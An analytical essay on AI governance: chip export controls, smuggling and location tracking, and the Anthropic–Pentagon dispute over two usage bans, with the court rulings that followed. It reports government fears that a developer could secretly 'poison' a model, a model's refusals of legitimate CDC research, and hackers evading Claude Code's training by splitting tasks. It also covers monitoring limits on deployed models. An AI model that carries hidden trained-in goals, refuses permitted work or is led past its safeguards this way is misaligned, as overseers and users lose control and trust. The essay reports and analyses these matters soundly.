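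Nvidia stopped these shipments in November. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason. A chip company can refuse to sell, and Nvidia gave up only about 2% of its quarterly revenue by doing so. But stopping sales gives Nvidia no control over chips that customers already have.

### Smuggled chips

Chips also reach China without a licence. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the usual route, in which a distributor or shell company legally imports chips into a third country such as Malaysia, then re-exports them under false labels. Shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had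 secretly reached China in three months, and contrasts this with Jensen Huang's statement on a visit to Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

American prosecutors allege smuggling on a similar scale. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional committee's account of two cases. The Justice Department brought charges in November 2025 over chips that allegedly went to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and in 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. Singapore separately charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for DeepSeek. These are charges rather than convictions, but the number of separate investigations makes Huang's denial hard to accept.

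The published figures cannot be combined to estimate total smuggling. The Financial Times counted chips over three months, while the American charges concern particular defendants. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds' office cited reports of at least eight networks with deals above $100 million each, which implies more than $800 million but gives no upper limit. Some chips may be counted in more than one of these figures, and none includes undetected smuggling.

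The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. US authorities are investigating the company, which denies diverting chips to China. The purchase total does not show how many chips, if any, left Megaspeed's data centres, though it can be mistaken for a measure of diversion.

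A better estimate would start from legal imports and check how many chips are still where the importer said they would be. Malaysia may make this easier, because its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100, the H200's predecessor, draws up to about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load need about 7 megawatts before cooling. If a company had imported 10,000 and its building drew one megawatt, most of the chips would be idle or somewhere else.

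Rounds' office also said that some restricted chips had reached Chinese military research institutions and firms linked to the People's Liberation Army. If so, export controls failed to stop the buyers they were most meant to exclude. The chips did not necessarily go into weapons, because a military institute can use GPUs to simulate explosions, search documents for intelligence or forecast the weather.

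### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can rent chips in a data centre abroad does not need to smuggle them. For years BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A developer in Beijing could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, even though it could not lawfully have bought those chips.

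BIS changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China or another listed country access to a large amount of computing power. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, though recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

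"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, whether in one data centre or spread across several that share their work.

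A threshold of this size restricts training large models more than running them. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 750 of them have about 106 terabytes. A company just under the threshold could fit 18 copies of Kimi K3's weights in memory, at 5.6 terabytes each, though it would need some of that memory to answer requests.

In one case, the rule does depend on what the chips compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, because the bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content or include a model that can.

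Somebody has to check that a customer who claims the exemption runs only a recommender system. The chip cannot make this check, because recommender systems and chatbots both rely on multiplying tables of numbers. The exemption requires a filing with BIS, and data-centre operators must know who owns their customers. An operator might also inspect a customer's software or watch its network traffic, but the customer could change the software the day after an inspection.

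The rule tries to cover such changes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre later starts to provide restricted access, its owner or operator needs authorisation even for chips installed long before. American control over a chip now continues after the sale, at least in law. It is less clear whether BIS has the legal power to regulate the service. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Enforcement will depend largely on records kept by companies in other countries.

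### What a chip would have to know

Some researchers and legislators want to build controls into the chips so that enforcement relies less on paperwork. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, makes the general case for governing AI through hardware. The paper's reasons are that large collections of chips are easier to detect than data or algorithms, sellers can withhold chips from buyers, officials can count chips, and few companies can make the advanced ones. The paper also warns that poorly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

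The main proposals need different information, and none of it identifies the application.

| Control | What the chip or its software must know | What this reveals about the application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location verification | The chip's identity and how quickly it answers servers at known places | Nothing |
| Remote disabling | Whether an authorised party has sent a valid order or renewed a permission | Nothing |
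| Limits on linking chips | Which other chips it exchanges data with, and how fast | The possible scale of the job, but not its subject |
| The 2021 mining limiter | Whether the work matches one known algorithm | One specific use |

Location verification relies on the limited speed of signals. A server at a known place sends a request to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic signature that identifies it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, could not reply over fibre in less than about 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a nearby chip on a congested network can also reply slowly.

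A location check can help BIS find out that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but it cannot help if a Chinese company or a fraudster rents the chip in Malaysia.

Remote disabling would let someone stop a chip after it has been sold, somewhat like the override that Haas of Arm wanted for AI systems. The chip might stop when it receives a signed order, or it might need new permission every few months to keep working. In both designs the chip only checks a signature, so whoever holds the signing key has to learn about misuse from another source.

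Limiting which chips can link together would target the training of large models more directly. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. A chip that exchanged data at high speed only with an approved group of others would be of little use in a larger cluster, but could still run a game or a small scientific model. The 2022 export controls included a cruder version of this limit, a test for link speed. Chinese developers adapted to it. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

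Scale is also an imperfect sign of danger. A weather service may need thousands of linked chips, while a criminal group may need only a few to run a model someone else trained. The computing needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a limit that stops a dangerous training run today may not stop an equivalent one in three years.

A control could reveal what a chip is being used for only by examining the programs and data on it. For a language model, this would mean reading people's requests, as Anthropic's filters do on its own service. If Nvidia or a government did this through the hardware, it could see a hospital's patient records and a competitor's unreleased models.

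### Tracking by law and by contract

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

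The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had approved attaching it to the annual defence bill, and that the last senator whose consent they needed had agreed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

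Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

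Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time. Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports linked him to a former Megaspeed executive, and the board had reinstated him eleven days later. He was due to testify to Congress that week. The requirement may still prove useful, but the timing suggests that Nvidia's technical doubts were not the only reason for its earlier resistance.

World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes Fleet Intelligence as a small program on the customer's servers that collects basic operating information about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Fleet Intelligence is neither a satellite tracker inside the chip nor an off switch. Customers can use the results to show that they comply with export rules. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system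 estimates location partly from signal delay.

The program covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, only a sixth of the number of H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong. An operator who intends to smuggle chips could also stop running the program. If an operator has promised to report, failing to do so is at least a reason to send an inspector, and Nvidia can refuse to sell that company more chips. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia had disclosed no specific penalties for customers who fail to comply.

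World Journal, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia is also asking its cloud customers to guarantee that restricted companies will not use the chips remotely. The guarantee covers remote use, which location software cannot detect, but it depends on the cloud company knowing its own customers.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia made its fullest argument against built-in controls in August 2025, while American politicians were considering them and China was accusing the company of already putting them in its chips. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives over suspected tracking functions in the H20, a chip it sold in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia published its reply in English and Chinese.

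Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a secret way into a chip is a vulnerability, no matter who it is meant for, because criminals or hostile states may find it. The post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for officials. Researchers found flaws that let people tamper with the system, and its existence undermined users' confidence. Nvidia also says its GPUs are used in machines such as CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

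The risk of misuse or mistakes is a strong argument against a remote off switch in every chip. An attacker with one stolen signing key might be able to disable thousands of machines at once, and an official could disable the wrong ones by mistake. Designers could reduce the risk by limiting the switch to chips for large AI data centres or by requiring several parties to approve an order, but they could not eliminate it, because attackers could try to take over any switch that authorised people can operate remotely.

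The argument is weaker against location checks. A chip can sign a reply to show where it is without having any function that lets an outsider shut it down or read its data. Nvidia distinguished hardware backdoors from "optional software features, controlled by the user". Fleet Intelligence fits most of that description, since customers know about it and install it themselves, but it is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States. A smuggler could decline a location check that the user fully controlled.

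Privacy is still a reasonable concern even if the software never reads a customer's data. A supplier or a government could use records of when chips run, and how hard, to learn when a company is training a new model. A rule limiting what the software collects and who may see it would address much of this concern, and would also keep the software from revealing what the chips are used for.

Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a company that supplies servers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. He supports measures against smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region".

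### Rival chips and a concentrated supply chain

Huang has long argued that if American companies cannot sell to China, Chinese chipmakers will take the market and use the revenue to improve. His argument extends Dally's point that buyers who cannot get Nvidia's chips will go elsewhere. Suspicion of hidden tracking gives buyers another reason to do so. Beijing's encouragement of domestic processors gives the argument some support.

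Beijing's policy also weakens his argument. China restricted imports of the H200 after Washington had allowed its export, so looser American rules did not guarantee Nvidia the market. China may want its own chips whatever the United States does. Export controls could still speed up their development by leaving Chinese companies with fewer alternatives, but the sales figures don't show by how much.

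Supporters of controls reply that advanced chips have an unusually concentrated supply chain. Dally denied that any nation controls a chokepoint for AI. He had a good case for software and published research, but a weaker one for hardware. Nvidia relies mainly on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, to make its most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. A Chinese company that wants to replace Nvidia's best chips also has to replace much of this chain.

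The United States does not own the chain, however, and needs allies' cooperation to use it. The Match Act, another part of the December 2026 defence package, would press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. It would also give Washington some control over machines already there, because they need maintenance. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines, but lawmakers softened it to require American permission instead. A chipmaking machine eventually stops producing good chips if it is not serviced, whereas a GPU in a data centre can run for years without maintenance from Nvidia.

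## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a developer's limits against a government's demands

Once a developer delivers a language model to a customer's closed network, the model runs without the developer's involvement, as a GPU does in a customer's data centre. The US military received Claude this way, under terms that banned two uses. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both bans, Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work. The dispute tested authority, the condition that nobody can overrule the developer. It also produced court evidence that Anthropic can see and do little once Claude runs on a military network.

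### A contract with two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Pentagon staff used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partner companies. The partner on classified networks was Palantir, a data analytics firm. CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* reported in February 2026 that no other AI company yet had a model on those networks.

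Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. A source told CBS News that the ban on autonomous warfare was meant to keep Claude from making final targeting decisions without any human involvement. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

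In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, in a memorandum with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract to buy AI services.

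The Pentagon made its demand months before the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. CBS News traced the standoff to the military's use of Claude in that operation, which may have made the dispute worse but did not start it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a military software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Judge Rita Lin did not name the operation or explain the executive's concern in her order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

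Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that the military could not do without it.

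Amodei refused in public on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. Hegseth then ordered the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, as worded, covered work unrelated to defence.

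### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon's first argument is that elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the fate of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and the law already restricts what soldiers and intelligence officers may do. When CBS News asked who would be liable if AI contributed to a mistaken strike, a defence official replied that legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user.

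Its second argument is that a developer's limits could stop the military from using a model in an emergency. Officials asked Anthropic to imagine an intercontinental missile flying towards the United States. Michael said in February that the military might come to depend on a model and then be "prevented from using it" in an urgent situation. He stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it.

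Anthropic defended its two bans on different grounds. It defended the weapons ban by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough. Language models sometimes produce confident but false statements, and a source told CBS News that without human judgment such errors could lead to unintended escalation or a failed mission. This objection could stop applying as models improve. Amodei said that the limits came from what Anthropic knew about its models' failures, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

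Anthropic argued that surveillance law lags behind the technology. An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records about Americans. Reading them all used to take more staff than the agency had, which protected people's privacy even where no statute did. A model can read them all and write a profile of each person, so surveillance becomes far more thorough without any change in the law. Amodei added in a January essay that AI needs few people to operate it. This removes another safeguard, because officials who might refuse an improper order are no longer needed to carry it out.

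The emergency argument is a good objection to the phone call but a weaker one to the bans themselves. If Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement was a poor one, because nobody should have to call a supplier during a missile attack. But the bans covered two kinds of use, and it is unclear whether shooting down a missile would have counted as lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond these policies.

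The argument about democracy is harder to answer. A company can drop its own ban when it changes its mind, and nobody elected the people who wrote it. But "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as legislators have considered the use, and they may exempt military AI, as the EU's AI Act does for purely military systems. If Anthropic is right about surveillance, Congress could fix the problem with a statute. Until it does, somebody has to decide on uses the law doesn't address, and the Pentagon says the user should.

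Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon could switch to another supplier, and he repeatedly offered to help with the move. The government could therefore have resolved the dispute by ending the contract.

### Control inside a closed network

Michael gave the Pentagon's official reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its limits. He described Claude as a black box under the control of a hostile party, possibly with hidden back doors.

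Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They said the company has almost no control over Claude after delivery. The table compares their account with Anthropic's powers over Claude on its own service.

| Control | On Anthropic's own service | On the Pentagon's systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained behaviour | Anthropic can replace the model when it chooses | Stays as it was at delivery |
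| Monitoring | Filters detect harmful requests and can block some | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and it cannot block anything |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can ban an account that breaks it | A contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce |
| New versions | Anthropic decides when to release them | The Pentagon and cloud companies test each one, and the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it |
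| Switching off | Anthropic can cut off a customer | Anthropic cannot shut the model down |

Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. It also cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, because changing the model means training a replacement, which then has to pass the Pentagon's tests.

These declarations served Anthropic's interest in appearing powerless, since a company that cannot access or change a model cannot sabotage it. On other occasions, Anthropic has good reason to stress how well it enforces its policies. Its account is still credible because the government had strong reason to contradict it and had access to the systems, but offered no contrary evidence. Government lawyers even relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing.

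The government changed its argument instead. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access to the deployed model was "not DoW's true concern" and arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version by training the company's own moral and policy judgments into it.

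This later worry is more plausible than the first. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, and testers can check only the situations they think of, so tests are likely to cover rare emergencies least well. But this is true of every language model supplier. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its distrust of the company as the only reason to single it out. The government also did not dispute that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

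Anthropic therefore had three kinds of influence over Claude on these networks. It could train the model before delivery, rely on the Pentagon to keep a contractual promise, or decline to supply the next version. Only training directly affects how Claude responds to a request. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) without Anthropic needing to monitor their use. The company then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

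Training would be a poor way to enforce the ban on surveillance, however. Sorting messages and connecting names to addresses are ordinary steps in analysing foreign intelligence, which Anthropic's policy allowed. Claude would have to work out from the documents it was given whether the people in them were Americans and how many others the agency was examining. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 got past its training by dividing their work into innocent-looking tasks, and an intelligence agency may divide its work in the same way without meaning to deceive the model.

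Anthropic has several ways to notice a breach on its own service, even if it misses many. On a classified network, it would depend on a leak, an investigation or an admission from the customer. So when the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop the two bans, it was asking the company to give up a promise that the company could not check. The promise still has value because government lawyers and officials read contracts, and an official who doubts an order can cite a written ban. That may be why the Pentagon fought so hard over terms that Anthropic could not enforce.

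Anthropic feared that Claude would make a lethal mistake, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse a lawful order. Dally's premise that a model reliably does only what its makers train it to do would have reassured both sides, but both assumed it was false.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes on 3 March, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert such a system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and lets agencies exclude contractors and subcontractors that pose supply chain risks.

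Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the § 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's wider ban on 26 March, then ruled against them on 27 August. She held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law required him to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to congressional committees did not discuss them. The department's rules required its intelligence under secretary to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead.

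Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Her evidence included Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and a complaint in the memorandum about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to issue his order at all, because it lacked support.

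By contrast, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had already declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The order settled only whether the designation would stay in force while the case continued.

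On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

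| Issue | Judge Lin, § 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No, a reasonable fear that its product will fail is enough |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get fair procedure? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards |
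| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The two rulings are compatible on intent. The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of § 3252 or her finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but it held that § 4713 does not require one. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that § 4713 requires the same malicious intent as § 3252 and that Hegseth had therefore used it unlawfully.

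The rulings conflict on why the government acted, and there is evidence for each. Hegseth tied his ultimatum to a contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation. But a disagreement over that term does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not buy it for unrelated work, which supports Lin's. The rulings may differ partly because Lin was judging those sweeping orders as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only the narrower § 4713 designation.

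The courts also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the CDC, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin treated the CDC episode as a problem with Claude's commercial version that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had approved the use that one of his executives questioned.

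The D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies even if Anthropic has no access to the deployed model. It is enough that the model refuses requests because of its training, whatever the developer intended. Taken literally, this reasoning could apply to every developer, since all of them train their models to decline some requests. A supplier might then have to remove refusals that the Pentagon dislikes or risk exclusion.

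Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's complaint that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent at least shows that judges can reasonably disagree about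 the statute.

### Six months to remove a model

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week. An agency whose staff use a chatbot through a website can block the site and find them another chatbot.

The Pentagon gave itself much longer. On 5 March its chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. Contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the government, and their trade associations told the court that members would have to re-engineer those products to keep their contracts. Some had used Claude to produce parts of what they delivered, and had no clear guidance on whether those parts were allowed.

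Lin's order of 27 August, five days before the deadline, still refers to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use" at the department, so the removal was apparently unfinished. Her March injunction had reduced the pressure to remove them, though it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers and did not affect the § 4713 designation. Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers argued in the California case that nobody had yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

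In October, Steptoe noted that the department had told certain contractors to remove Anthropic's products but had not yet posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do before the exclusion applies broadly. The slow removal suggests that a customer can also lose some control over where a model is used, because the Pentagon could order Claude out of its systems but first had to find every product that contained it.

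### The terms that rivals accepted

The Pentagon had other suppliers. In 2025 it had also awarded $200 million contracts to OpenAI, xAI and Google, which had pulled out of a military AI project in 2018. A senior official told CBS News in February 2026 that xAI had agreed to let its Grok model be used in classified settings and that other companies were close to doing the same. Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, so a company that signed afterwards presumably accepted it, whatever else its agreement contains.

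OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its own. The best-known description of the safeguards in OpenAI's deal comes from an internal memo by Amodei, which The Information published and Lin's order quotes. Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor within hours of losing a major customer, so his judgment is somewhat less reliable.

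Such a safeguard can still be judged by who sees what the layer flags and who can act on it. Claude Gov also had a layer of a kind, but Anthropic could not read its scores, and the layer could not stop a request. If OpenAI's staff can see alerts from a classified network and block a use, the company has kept more control than Anthropic had. If only the Pentagon can do those things, the layer helps the Pentagon police itself, which may be useful but gives OpenAI no way to enforce its own limits.

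Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. Their employers' willingness to sell on the Pentagon's terms, however, weakened Anthropic's position.

### How a government overrules a developer

A government that rejects a developer's limits can buy from another supplier instead of punishing the developer. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling does not require it to accept limits on Claude. Anthropic won protection from punishment in her court, but it did not win the right to decide how the military uses AI.

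Exclusion is harsher because it affects the developer's other customers. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026, though Lin's injunction prevented much of the loss. A smaller developer might have given in before a judge could hear the case.

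A government can also try to force a developer to supply its model. Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act but did not use it, so no court has decided whether the Act could make a developer provide a model without its usage limits. He still declared in a post on 27 February that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, even though the government was calling the company a security risk. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out.

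Compulsion would also pose a practical problem. The Pentagon could keep using the copy of Claude it already had, since Anthropic cannot switch it off. But Anthropic's researchers would have to train a better one, and officials who suspect those researchers of sabotage would have little reason to trust a model they made under duress.

Anthropic's strongest protection may have been that the government wanted its next model. In April, while the designation was in force, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Amodei could refuse the Pentagon's terms and still get a meeting because Anthropic had something officials could not easily get elsewhere. Such an advantage lasts for months, according to estimates of how quickly other developers catch up, while a contract for a military system can run for years.

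## Google and Microsoft: what happens when one supplier withdraws

Anthropic could bargain with the Pentagon because few companies could match its best model. Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025 each withdrew services from a military customer that could buy something similar elsewhere. No government forced either company to continue, so what happened next depended mostly on whether another supplier could provide the same service.

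### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The Intercept (2018) reported that the military wanted help with images from a fleet of 1,100 drones, partly to aim strikes against the Islamic State more accurately. Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, which helped conceal its role. Executives told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

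Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google kept working on Maven until then, so the Pentagon had about nine months to prepare. At the time, Greene's division was pursuing a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

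Google then published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the company removed this pledge from its website in February 2025. The next year, Google joined the suppliers that let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

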